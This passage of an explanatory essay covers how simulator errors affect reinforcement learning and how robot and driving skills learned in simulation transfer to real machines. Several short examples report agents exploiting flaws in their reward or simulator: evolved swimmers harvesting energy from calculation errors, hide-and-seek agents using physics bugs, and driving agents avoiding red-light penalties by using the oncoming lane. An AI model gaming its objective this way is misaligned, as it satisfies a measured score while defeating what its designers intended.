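If a simulator misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step (ε = 0.001) and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to 9.9 out of a possible 100. This bound contains the factor 1/(1−γ) twice because each error can affect every later step and a new error can occur at each step. With γ = 0.999, the bound rises to 999 out of a possible 1,000, so it guarantees almost nothing.

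This limit describes the worst case, and slightly overstates it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the usual proof can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. Their corrected limits are about 9.0 out of 100 for the first example and 500 out of 1,000 for the second. They also found a case that reaches the limit exactly. In a delivery robot version of that case, the robot earns 1 per step while it works. It never breaks down in the simulator, but in the world it has a probability ε of breaking down permanently at each step. Its value is 100 in the simulator and about 91 in the world. Few errors are this bad, since most are neither permanent nor always costly.

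The possible loss doubles when a designer uses the simulator to choose a policy, because the simulator's estimates may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the one that is actually best.

The lemma also gives every state equal weight. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version that weights each error by how often the policy visits that state, so a gross error about a street does no harm if the robot never goes there.

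Total variation is a blunt measure of error for physical simulators. If a simulator predicts one exact position for the car and the true position is a millimetre away, the total variation is 1, the largest possible, even though the millimetre may never matter. The lemma therefore gives no useful guarantee for the braking car. It is more useful for explaining how errors build up than for calculating their effect.

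### Errors that grow, and errors that training finds

A simulated episode, or rollout, is a chain of predictions in which each one starts from the result of the last. Lobel and Parr prove that, with an error of at most ε per step, the simulated and true futures still share at least (1−ε)^t of their probability after t steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. Physical errors can also accumulate. A robot whose simulated heading is one degree off is less than two centimetres out after one metre and 1.75 metres out after 100, which may put it in the road. But if the robot watches the kerb and steers back towards the middle of the pavement, it corrects the error at every step, so a policy can work well even when its simulator's long forecasts would be very inaccurate.

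Optimisation makes simulator errors more harmful, because training searches for whatever scores best in the simulator. For example, one of a thousand candidate policies might earn 50 points in the real world and the others 40. If the simulator scores 990 of them correctly and overrates ten of the poorer ones by 20 points, its average error is only 0.2 points. But those ten now score 60, so training picks one of them, and in the real world it earns 10 points less than the best policy would have.

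*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a real case in which researchers evolved virtual swimming creatures in a simulator. It calculated movement with Euler's method, which advances in small steps and treats motion as constant within each step. The method worked well for typical motion, but the creatures evolved movements for which it didn't, gaining "free energy" from the calculation errors and swimming at impossible speeds. After the researchers patched the simulator, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Variation and a score are enough to produce this kind of exploitation, without any intelligence. Patching doesn't always end it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how agents that played hide-and-seek kept finding new bugs in a physics simulator, and eventually got round the hiders' forts by surfing on boxes.

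A simulator that is a learned model tends to make errors in situations its data don't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma that splits the error in a policy's value into two parts: the model's inaccuracy on its data, and how far the policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Training can increase the second part without limit. In the ANYmal study, the policies that failed produced simulated states and commands about seven times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy did.

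One defence is to restrict the policy to behaviour that the simulator models accurately. The robotic fish's designers let their policy adjust only a few swimming parameters, so the physics had to be right only for the motions those parameters could produce. In simulation, a policy that controlled the motor directly had commanded rapid oscillations that the real motor can't reproduce. The designers never tried the direct-control policy on the real fish, however, so they can't show that the restriction made the difference.

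### What a simulator can safely get wrong

A small error in a simulator can ruin what is learned in it, but a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. Many planning methods start with a guess v at the value of each state and improve it by repeating an update, known as the Bellman operator:

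new v(s) = average of [reward + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions the policy might take in s and the states s′ that might follow, and the planner needs a model to calculate it. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose that a dog ahead of the delivery robot is equally likely to go left or right, but the simulator makes it go left nine times in ten. The total variation is 0.4, which is a very large error under the lemma. If the robot can pass the dog equally well on either side, both next states have the same value, say 7. The average is then 7 with either set of probabilities, and the error has no effect. But if the robot also has a second job for which the dog's position matters, so that left is worth 7 and right is worth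 3, the same simulator is no longer good enough, because it gives an average of 6.6 when the true average is 5.

Grimm and colleagues proved that this happens in general. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the world, until only the true one is left. In a world with ten states and two actions, it takes 180 numbers to specify the transition probabilities. If a model must match the world for two suitably different policies and five functions, up to 100 of these numbers can still be free, but with ten functions none are.

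They also showed that a learner with limited capacity can go wrong by aiming for general accuracy. The model that best predicts all transitions may be unsuitable for planning, even when another model of the same size would be perfect. If an agent can't represent everything, as the Big World Hypothesis holds, it should use its capacity to represent what affects its decisions.

DeepMind's MuZero does roughly this. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model to predict only the next reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would favour. The model's internal state need not resemble a Go board, but MuZero still played Go slightly better than its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules. It trained with about a tenth of a second of search per move, yet matched AlphaZero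 when both searched for ten seconds per move. It set new records on 57 Atari games, but the benefit of searching levelled off early there, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero is also close to what Javed recommends, since the agent makes its own simulator and corrects it from play.

MuZero's model is accurate for a narrower range of behaviour than the theory would suggest. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three simple games and compared the models' forecasts with the truth. The errors grew with the length of the forecast, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely chose. Normally, MuZero's search favours moves that are already probable under its policy, which mostly keeps it where the model is accurate. When He and colleagues removed that preference and made the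 search rely on simulated play instead of learned value estimates, planning failed completely in two of the games. The training objective may be partly responsible. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that objectives of MuZero's type, as normally used, don't always lead to the correct model and values. So MuZero's success is good evidence that a model can leave out most of the world, but weaker evidence that such a model can guide an agent to behaviour very different from what the agent has already tried.

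State abstraction also leaves things out. It sorts situations into groups, and the agent treats all the situations in a group alike. Mustakim and Lehnert's example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an infinite grid, where the agent learns after each move only whether it has got closer to a hidden goal. An abstraction with eight directions of movement is enough for the agent to find the goal without a map, in nearly the shortest time, from any distance. Practice within three steps of the goal can therefore prepare an agent for much longer searches.

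The number of groups has to be a compromise, because an agent with too few can't express the best policy, and one with too many will encounter groups in deployment that it hardly saw in training. In Mustakim and Lehnert's experiment, the agent grouped situations by its last few moves and the responses to them, and remembering four steps worked much better than remembering one or two. Their theory predicts that an upper limit on the loss falls and then rises as the number of groups grows, although this depends on an assumption about how visits are spread among the groups. Such a small abstraction works for only one game, since an agent that knows only which way is warmer couldn't return to a place it passed an hour ago.

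### Training across many simulators

Designers who can't tell which simulator is right can train the agent across many simulators with varied parameters, so that the real world resembles a case it has already met. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes this method, called domain randomisation, as a way to stop a policy from fitting the quirks of any single simulator. It can work very well. The policy in *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on a real excavator, compared with less than 20 per cent without the main randomisation.

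Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when it should succeed. In their model, each practice episode takes place in a simulator drawn at random from a set of M, and the agent isn't told which. Training finds the policy with the best average result. They then measure the sim-to-real gap, which is how much less this policy earns in the real world, over a job of H steps, than the best possible policy would. The gap is at most of the order of

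D √(M³ H log(MH))

The total gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, H, so the loss per step shrinks as the job gets longer. A job a hundred times as long has about a tenth of the loss per step, because the agent can use its early steps to work out which world it is in and then act accordingly. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of H.

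The guarantee requires the real world to be one of the simulators in the set. The policy must also have memory, because an agent that forgets what has just happened can't work out which world it is in. For a continuous range of parameters, a reasonable share of the simulators must be close to the real world, and the policy's results must change smoothly from one simulator to the next. Finally, D, the largest average number of steps an agent needs to get from any state to any other, must be finite, so the agent must be able to recover from every mistake. Otherwise, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

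The braking car violates the last condition, because it can't discover that the road is slippery by crashing and then carry on. Randomisation may still help by making the car cautious. If it practises with friction as low as 0.4, where it needs 51 metres to stop, it may learn to brake from 51 metres whenever it can't tell how slippery the road is. But training maximises the average reward, so if slippery roads are rare and the penalty for a crash is modest, the best policy may accept some crashes.

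Domain randomisation is thus mainly a remedy for wrong parameters. Trying a thousand values of friction doesn't simulate brakes that fade as they heat up. If every simulator in the set lacks a mechanism that exists in the real world, the real world isn't in the set and the guarantee doesn't apply. Making the set very large can also weaken the guarantee. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the limit on the gap can grow with roughly the cube of the number of simulators, and recommends using recordings from the real system to concentrate on the plausible ones.

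### Why general agents need accurate models

Value equivalence and abstraction make a simulator's errors acceptable by restricting what the agent will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that this justification does not apply to agents that can do almost anything.

A simulator error that is harmless when the goal is short can be serious when the goal is long. Suppose a gate on the delivery robot's route has a 50 per cent chance of being open on each visit, but a 60 per cent chance in the simulator. If the robot has to predict whether the gate will be open on a single visit, it predicts "open" and is right half the time. No other prediction would do better, so the error does no harm. Now suppose the robot has to predict, before making 50 visits, whether the gate will be open on more than 27 of them. In the simulator this happens about 77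 per cent of the time, so the robot predicts that it will, but in the world it happens only 24 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues use such choices to extract a model from an agent. An observer can estimate the probability the agent acts on by changing the number 27 and noting where the agent switches from one bet to the other. If the agent does well in the world, that probability must be near the true one.

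Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always observes the state completely. The agent accepts goals as instructions and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then, for n greater than 1, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

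√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 51 subgoals must contain a model accurate to about 0.1. For goals of 5,001 subgoals, the model must be accurate to about 0.01. So an agent trained in a sufficiently inaccurate simulator must fail at some long goals in the real world, however well it learned.

The requirement is loose for rare events. If an event's true probability is 0.001, the agent with 51 subgoals may be wrong by up to 0.007. Richens and colleagues showed in a second theorem that an agent pursuing only immediate results needs no model. In their experiment with a random world of 20 states, the agents didn't have to meet the strict standard. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

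The assumption that the agent sees everything fits a big world poorly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes it and also allows agents to act at random, as long as δ is below one half. But the goals in that proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without ever knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also points out that the result might fail if the agent had to act quickly.

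The proof requires an agent to succeed only at a small family of goals, such as betting on how often a gate is open. Robots are unlikely to be given such goals, and an agent could be bad at them and still do many useful jobs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a broadly useful agent needs an accurate model of everything. It also doesn't require the model to come from real experience, since the agent could learn it from an accurate simulator.

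Richens and colleagues conclude, much as Sutton does, that some learning during use will be necessary in domains where nobody can learn a good model in advance, because no one can guarantee that an agent will cope with long tasks there. Combined with the Big World Hypothesis, their theorem also implies that every agent has to be narrow to some degree. If the world contains more independent facts about what follows what than an agent can store, then no agent can meet the theorem's standard for long goals everywhere, whether it learned from simulated or real data.

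This makes the fourth step of Javed and Sutton's argument, that an agent must keep learning from the world because the errors matter so much, far stronger for some agents than for others. The makers of a robot that delivers parcels on one street can list what its decisions depend on, measure those things and ignore the rest. Each new job lengthens the list and can make a harmless error, like the one about the dog, harmful. Nobody can write the list in advance for an assistant that is supposed to accept any request.

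## How well do skills learned in simulated physics carry over to real machines?

An engineer building a simulator for one physical job, such as walking or grasping, can at least try to list what it must model accurately. Engineers usually start with a physics engine, a hand-written program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Physics engines have many known errors, yet robots trained in them have walked, raced and handled objects in the real world.

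### What physics engines get wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the known errors, describes contact as one of the worst problems. When a rubber fingertip presses on a mug, the rubber deforms, the friction changes with sliding speed, and the fingertip can switch between sticking, slipping and losing contact. To save computing time, physics engines model this with a few contact points, simplified friction and imaginary springs. These shortcuts can produce forces that don't exist and grasps that are unstable for no physical reason. Most engines also treat every object and robot part as perfectly rigid, so they simulate cloth, rope and slightly flexible robot arms incorrectly.

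In most simulators, a motor delivers the commanded torque, or turning force, instantly and exactly. Real motors lag, have play in their gears and don't respond to very small commands. Their built-in electronics also filter commands, often in ways that only the manufacturer knows. A battery's voltage drops under heavy load, which weakens a real robot when it tries to accelerate hard. Messages between the robot's parts can arrive late or get lost. Motors heat up, and joints wear and loosen.

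Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Many simulators add random errors of a fixed size to each measurement, but a real depth camera's errors depend on distance, lighting and the surface in view, and it often returns no reading at the edges of objects.

Many of these errors come from mechanisms missing from the simulator rather than wrong parameter values, so the theoretical guarantee for domain randomisation doesn't cover them. Aljalbout and colleagues nevertheless write that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor required. They distinguish the reality gap, the difference between simulator and world, from the performance gap, the difference between the rewards that one policy earns in each. A policy that tolerates a large reality gap may have a small performance gap. A small performance gap isn't enough for successful transfer, since a robot that never moves does equally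 badly in both. The last step of their recipe is to test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator and train again, which is the cycle of human repairs that Javed objects to.

### A hand, a walking robot and a racing drone

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The researchers used automatic domain randomisation, which starts with a single simulator and widens the range of its settings as the policy improves. They did not try to measure how the real cube moves. Over several months the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

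In the test, the hand had to carry out a fixed sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, so it needed dexterity but didn't have to work out the solution. The best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six, using a cube with sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When it relied on cameras alone, it never finished and got halfway only twice. A policy trained with ranges chosen by people averaged fewer than two of the 43 steps.

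The researchers also tested a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to up to 50 requested positions, one after another. The table gives the average number of successes per trial, over 500 simulated trials and ten real ones.

| Policy | Simulated hand | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy, original result | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
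| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The earlier policy did much worse when the researchers retested it, presumably because both the hand and the simulator had changed. Its original success had taken months of manual tuning to one set-up. This supports Javed's complaint about human labour, although automatic randomisation then replaced much of that tuning and gave better results.

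Randomisation had an even larger effect on vision. A network trained on unvaried simulated images misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. Training on varied images raised the error in simulation to 6.5 degrees but cut the error in reality to 7.8 degrees, making the network usable there.

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich had to deal with the motor friction and wear that Sutton says no synthetic data can capture. The rigid parts of their four-legged robot, ANYmal, behave much as textbook physics predicts, but its motors contain springs and several layers of software that nobody had modelled accurately.

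Hwangbo and colleagues made the robot step up and down in simple patterns, disturbed it by hand and recorded its motors for less than four minutes. Because the robot has twelve identical motors, this gave them more than a million samples. They trained a small neural network to predict a motor's torque from its recent movements and commands, and added it to an otherwise hand-written simulator. They also varied the simulated robot's weight and shape slightly to allow for measurement errors. Each policy then took at most eleven hours to train on an ordinary computer.

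The real robot reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation, and broke its own speed record by 25 per cent. Another policy learned to get up after a fall and, after one adjustment, succeeded from all nine positions the researchers tried. By contrast, policies trained with an idealised motor fell before completing a single step, as did policies trained with a hand-written motor model, even though the researchers had spent more than a week tuning it.

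Sutton is therefore right that a hand-written simulator can get motors badly wrong, and that these errors can matter a great deal. But a few minutes of real data were enough to correct them. The policies also kept working unchanged through more than three months of heavy use, even though the robot's weight changed by about two kilograms and it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. Wear did not make further learning necessary for this job over this period, though it might for a robot that works for years.

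Sutton's other physical example was the way a drone interacts with its surroundings. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between a drone called Swift and three human champions on a track with seven gates. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

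Swift first trained in simulation for 50 minutes. It then flew on the real track for a total of about 50 seconds, while external cameras recorded its true position. Kaufmann and colleagues used the recordings to model how far the drone's estimates of its own position drifted and how its real acceleration differed from the simulated one. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further. A second round of corrections brought almost no improvement, so the process could end early for this narrow task.

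More than those 50 seconds of real data went into the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues had also fitted its aerodynamic model to flights on the same track, and its motor controller model to the drone's logs. They report that policies without the final corrections, including one trained with domain randomisation, couldn't complete a lap once the conditions became more realistic. But they ran that comparison in simulation, so it is weaker evidence than the races. Swift is also a specialist that never learned to recover from a crash and may fail if the lighting changes the look of the track.

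### Robots that have never seen real robot data

By 2026 researchers were training robots for a wider range of tasks without any real robot data. The clearest success is MolmoBot, a system from the Allen Institute for AI described in *MolmoB0T* (2026). Its designers generated 1.7 million demonstrations in simulated rooms, in which scripted planners picked up objects, moved them and opened doors and drawers. They varied the lighting, surfaces, friction, weights and camera positions. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, then learned to imitate the demonstrations.

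MolmoBot controlled a real robot arm that had to pick up objects and put them somewhere else. It succeeded in 79.2 per cent of 120 trials across four settings at two institutions, compared with 39.2 per cent for π0.5, a leading rival that had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. For this job, a large amount of simulated data was more useful than a large amount of real data.

But much of MolmoBot's lead over π0.5 must come from its design or from the model it was built on. The researchers also trained a model with the same design as π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on their simulated demonstrations. It scored 46.5 per cent, far above the original π0 but only slightly above π0.5.

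MolmoBot was much less successful with doors. A version that specialised in them opened 77.7 per cent of doors in simulation, but succeeded in only two of nine real trials. It grasped the handle in four of the nine. Hardware faults disrupted these trials and there were only nine, so they don't show how much of the drop came from the simulator. The researchers excluded soft objects and tasks with more complicated contact from the training because these are hard to simulate accurately. They also write that reliable use in the real world may still require data from the place where the robot will work.

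*FetchMan* (2026) reports that a real G1 humanoid, trained without real-world data from the task, walked to a target and grasped it in 73.3 per cent of trials using only its head and wrist cameras. The result depended heavily on the vision encoder, the network that turns camera images into a form the policy can use. In simulation, a test version of the system succeeded 67 per cent of the time with an encoder called DINOv3 and 42 per cent with another called SigLIP. With SigLIP, it never completed the full task on the real robot. The researchers think DINOv3 is better at representing shapes, which differ less between simulation and reality than colours and textures do.

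This can't be the whole explanation, since MolmoBot also uses a SigLIP encoder with fixed weights and works well on a real arm. The two systems differ in their robots, tasks and training data, any of which could explain why the same type of encoder failed in only one of them.

Both systems learned to move in simulation, but they learned much of what the world looks like from real data that didn't come from robots. MolmoBot's vision-language model had learned from a huge collection of images and text before it saw any simulated rooms, and DINOv3 had learned from real photographs. MolmoBot handled unfamiliar types of objects about as well as familiar ones, and its designers suggest that the earlier training may be the reason.

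ZeroBot instead uses real data to build a new simulator for each job. It looks at the object in front of it, generates a three-dimensional model and practises on that model in simulation. According to *ZeroBot* (2026), it learns to move an unfamiliar object into a chosen position within minutes, without demonstrations or earlier training of the policy. This weakens Javed's objection that every simulator needs a team of engineers, because nobody has to model each new object by hand, although people still had to design the general method and the physics engine.

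A more modest result comes from *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), which describes a system that learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and succeeded in 14 of 40 real trials, or 35 per cent. On average, it did better than comparison policies that had learned from 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task, but those policies had a different design. In *SimToolReal* (2026), a robot hand learned to use tools by practising with randomly generated tool-like shapes. It then coped well in 120 real trials with 12 everyday tools, from thin markers to thick hammers, none of which it had practised with.

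### Why walking transfers better than handling objects

Simulated practice has so far produced more reliable walking than handling of objects. ANYmal followed random commands for five minutes without a failure in 2019, and *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) shows it climbing onto a platform 0.9 metres high. MolmoBot fails at about one in five attempts to move an object across a table. These results come from different robots and different tests, so they don't measure the gap between the two skills, but the physics suggests several reasons for it.

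When a robot walks, the hardest thing to model is usually the robot itself, which changes little from day to day. Hwangbo and colleagues measured their robot's motors once and could use the result for running, turning and getting up. When a robot handles objects, much of the difficulty lies in the objects, which differ in shape, weight, friction and softness, so measurements of a mug are little help in modelling a bag of rice.

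Feet and hands also make contact differently. A foot usually meets hard ground with a large force, and Hwangbo and colleagues used a simulator that treated both as rigid and was accurate enough. A hand has to hold an object with several small contacts that may slide or roll, often while the fingers hide the object from the cameras. Aljalbout and colleagues write that errors in simulated contact are especially harmful when robots handle objects.

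Walking also gives a robot more chances to correct itself than handling objects does. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the next step can compensate, but a dropped cup may be broken or out of reach. ANYmal could correct its steps without cameras, by sensing its own body and joints, so the early walking policies avoided the visual errors that ruined FetchMan's performance with the SigLIP encoder.

Robots can still learn handling skills in simulation, as the excavator trained with domain randomisation showed, even though loose material is hard to simulate. But an excavator's bucket can be a few centimetres off and still do its job, whereas a robot threading a needle has almost no room for error.

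### Cars that practise among copies of themselves

Self-driving cars were the main counterexample in the Sequoia Capital interview. Huang said the newest companies train mostly in simulation, with some further training for the real world, and that this had been very effective. Javed insisted that engineers must have kept correcting the simulators, and asked whether the only problems worth solving are those for which someone can first hire a large team to build a simulation. Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen when the car actually drove.

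Huang named no companies and gave no figures, and Javed was guessing about how the companies worked. Both assumed that simulation alone would not be enough, so they disagreed less than it seemed. Even if the companies published their simulated and real mileage, the totals wouldn't show how much the real driving had contributed. For example, Swift's 50 seconds of recorded flight were a tiny part of its experience, but they were used to correct everything it practised afterwards.

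*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-documented example, Apple's GIGAFLOW, as a way to train a neural network to drive without any human driving data. Copies of a single network control up to 150 road users in each simulated world, including cyclists and pedestrians. The copies get rewards for reaching their destinations and staying in lane, and penalties for collisions and running red lights. The strength of each incentive varies between copies, so some drive cautiously and a few will drive against the traffic. They covered 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

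Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the driver on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best specialised systems on each without further training.

However, all three benchmarks are simulated or partly replayed. CARLA has hand-designed situations and cars that follow programmed rules. nuPlan and Waymax start from recordings of real traffic, but a formula then controls the other cars, and each test lasts only 8 to 14 seconds. The recordings do include some real-world features, such as actual street layouts, hidden objects and wrong or missing traffic-light readings. The driver handled these well even though its own simulator modelled sensor errors only crudely.

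The benchmarks also contain errors. In Waymax, the GIGAFLOW driver had 187 collisions in 44,097 tests, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of them. In most of the others, the test began with a collision already under way or a simulated car unavoidably hit the GIGAFLOW car. If they are right, the driver has almost reached the highest possible score, but further progress on this benchmark would be little evidence of safety on real streets.

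In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, the driver travelled more than 3 million kilometres between incidents on average. This isn't comparable to the roughly 829,000 kilometres that human drivers in the United States travel per crash reported to the police, because the simulated cars were surrounded by copies of themselves, all set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances for this test.

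Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. The GIGAFLOW driver receives a list of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, whereas a real car has to work these out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play drivers all relied on such lists, and describes a method for training from simulated camera images instead. Real drivers' behaviour is another obstacle. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that cars trained only with copies of themselves may drive unlike people and fail to coordinate with them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues add a small amount of human driving data to the training.

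A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia hopes to use the same approach for a real car. In the first stage, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two driving models in simulation on a detailed map of Tartu and tested them in CARLA. The models scored 30 and 29 out of 100 on CARLA's main set of routes, where GIGAFLOW had scored 93. They trained for the equivalent of 630 and 57 years of driving, compared with GIGAFLOW's 9,500, and their networks were about a tenth of the size. Unlike the Tartu models, GIGAFLOW had also trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so its test was partly on familiar roads.

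The Tartu team had to fix its simulator repeatedly. At first the cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so the team added a limit on friction. They replaced some of the sharpest steering angles with gentler ones because the cars couldn't keep straight. The drivers then made almost no progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls, until the team randomly varied the response to steering and acceleration during training.

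Some drivers also learned to run red lights without penalty by using the oncoming lane, because the simulator represented a red light as a line across the driver's own lane and penalised cars for crossing it. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently.

These repairs are what Javed described, and the team had to make them before its driver had controlled a real car. They don't show that the approach will fail on the road, since engineers can also learn from each failure. GIGAFLOW shows that a driver can learn in simulation to merge, overtake and negotiate crowded junctions without human examples. But its success is evidence only of transfer from one simulator to others, some of which contain recorded real-world data.

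### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator that isn't good enough for training might still be good enough for testing. Real trials are slow and expensive, so developers would like to compare many policies in simulation and try only the best on a robot.

Success rates in several recent simulators appear to track those on real machines. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 across three tasks. Both systems build their simulated scenes to resemble particular real ones.

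A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated and real scores are equal. If three policies succeed 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time in simulation but 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1. A developer could use the simulator to choose the best policy, but would expect it to succeed twice as often as it really does. WorldComposer's simulated scores correlated well with the real ones, and most were also close to them.

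Soft objects are harder. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares simulated and real results for robots that packed toys and threaded rope. The simulator generally showed correctly whether a policy was getting better or worse during training. In one case, the simulated and real success rates both peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had fallen sharply by 7,000. But for some policies the two rates were clearly different. The researchers ran only 16 to 27 trials at each stage, so chance may explain part of the difference. In 20 trials, a policy whose true success rate is 50 per cent will often score anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent.

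A simulator is also much better at predicting averages than single attempts, because a few millimetres' difference in a cup's position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore simulates 20 attempts for each real one, varying the starting positions within a two-centimetre square, and averages the results.

Some simulated benchmarks have barely been checked against reality. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulation with the real world on one task, putting a carrot on a plate, using three policies. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is encouraging but provides almost no evidence about other tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers should judge a simulator by comparing simulated and real trials, rather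 than trusting it merely because its images look realistic.

Simulated scores are least reliable when developers use them as a target. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulator and world can make it hard to improve a real robot by raising its simulated score. For example, when MolmoBot's designers increased the number of object types in its training from 10 to 100, its simulated performance improved, but its real performance soon stopped improving.

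OpenAI's block-turning results show how misleading a score can be when a policy is tested in the simulators where it trained. Across the seven policies tested on the 2019 set-up, the correlation between average simulated and real scores works out at about 0.69. The policy trained with manually chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one trained for the same time with automatic ranges, but only a fifth as well on the real hand. The simulated test used the same manually chosen ranges, so only the first policy had trained for exactly that test.

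The simulated tests probably favoured MolmoBot for the same reason. In simulation it succeeded more than six times as often as π0.5, which had learned from real robots, but in the real trials only twice as often. The simulated and real tasks weren't identical, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, π0.5's simulated success rate rose from 10 to 36 per cent after some training on MolmoBot's data, which suggests that many of its failures came from unfamiliarity with the simulator rather than a lack of skill.

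## Can a simulator stand in for other minds?

Sutton's most persuasive example of something a simulator can't contain is other people, such as the interviewers whose thoughts he wanted to know. In Apple's GIGAFLOW simulator, the pedestrians and other drivers were copies of the network in training, so it never encountered any controlled by a different network.

Real data, such as recordings of their earlier conversations, couldn't have shown him what they were thinking either. Simulating people for training is easier, because they only have to react to the agent roughly as real people would. Whether that is possible depends on how well one agent can model another and how accurate the model has to be for the task.

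### Room for a second mind

A delivery robot that held a full copy of another robot with the same capacity would have no memory left for a map or a list of parcels. It would also need all of its computing power to run the copy as fast as the original.

This assumes that the two robots have nothing in common. If they left the same factory with the same 100 gigabytes of software, and each has since recorded one gigabyte of its own experience, either can represent the other as "like me, except for this one gigabyte". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, measure such similarity by how much shorter a joint description is than two separate ones:

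similarity ≈ K(agent) + K(environment) − K(both together)

K is again the length of the shortest program, and the environment includes the other agents. The formula is informal and omits a constant. They prove that a learner that initially favours short programs will always treat its own behaviour as some evidence about its surroundings, because worlds where agents resemble each other take fewer bits to describe.

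People share bodies, languages and habits, so one person can model another with far fewer resources than the capacity argument suggests. A delivery robot has much less in common with its customers, but it rarely needs to model one completely.

### When each agent predicts the other

A different problem arises when the other agent is also making predictions. Two robots meet at a gap wide enough for only one. Robot A decides what to do by simulating robot B, but B decides by simulating A, so the simulated B starts to simulate A, and neither robot ever reaches an answer. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that simulation fails this way whenever programs depend on each other in a circle. A procedure meant to predict every program's output would fail in the same way as Wolpert's devices, because a program could run the procedure on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted.

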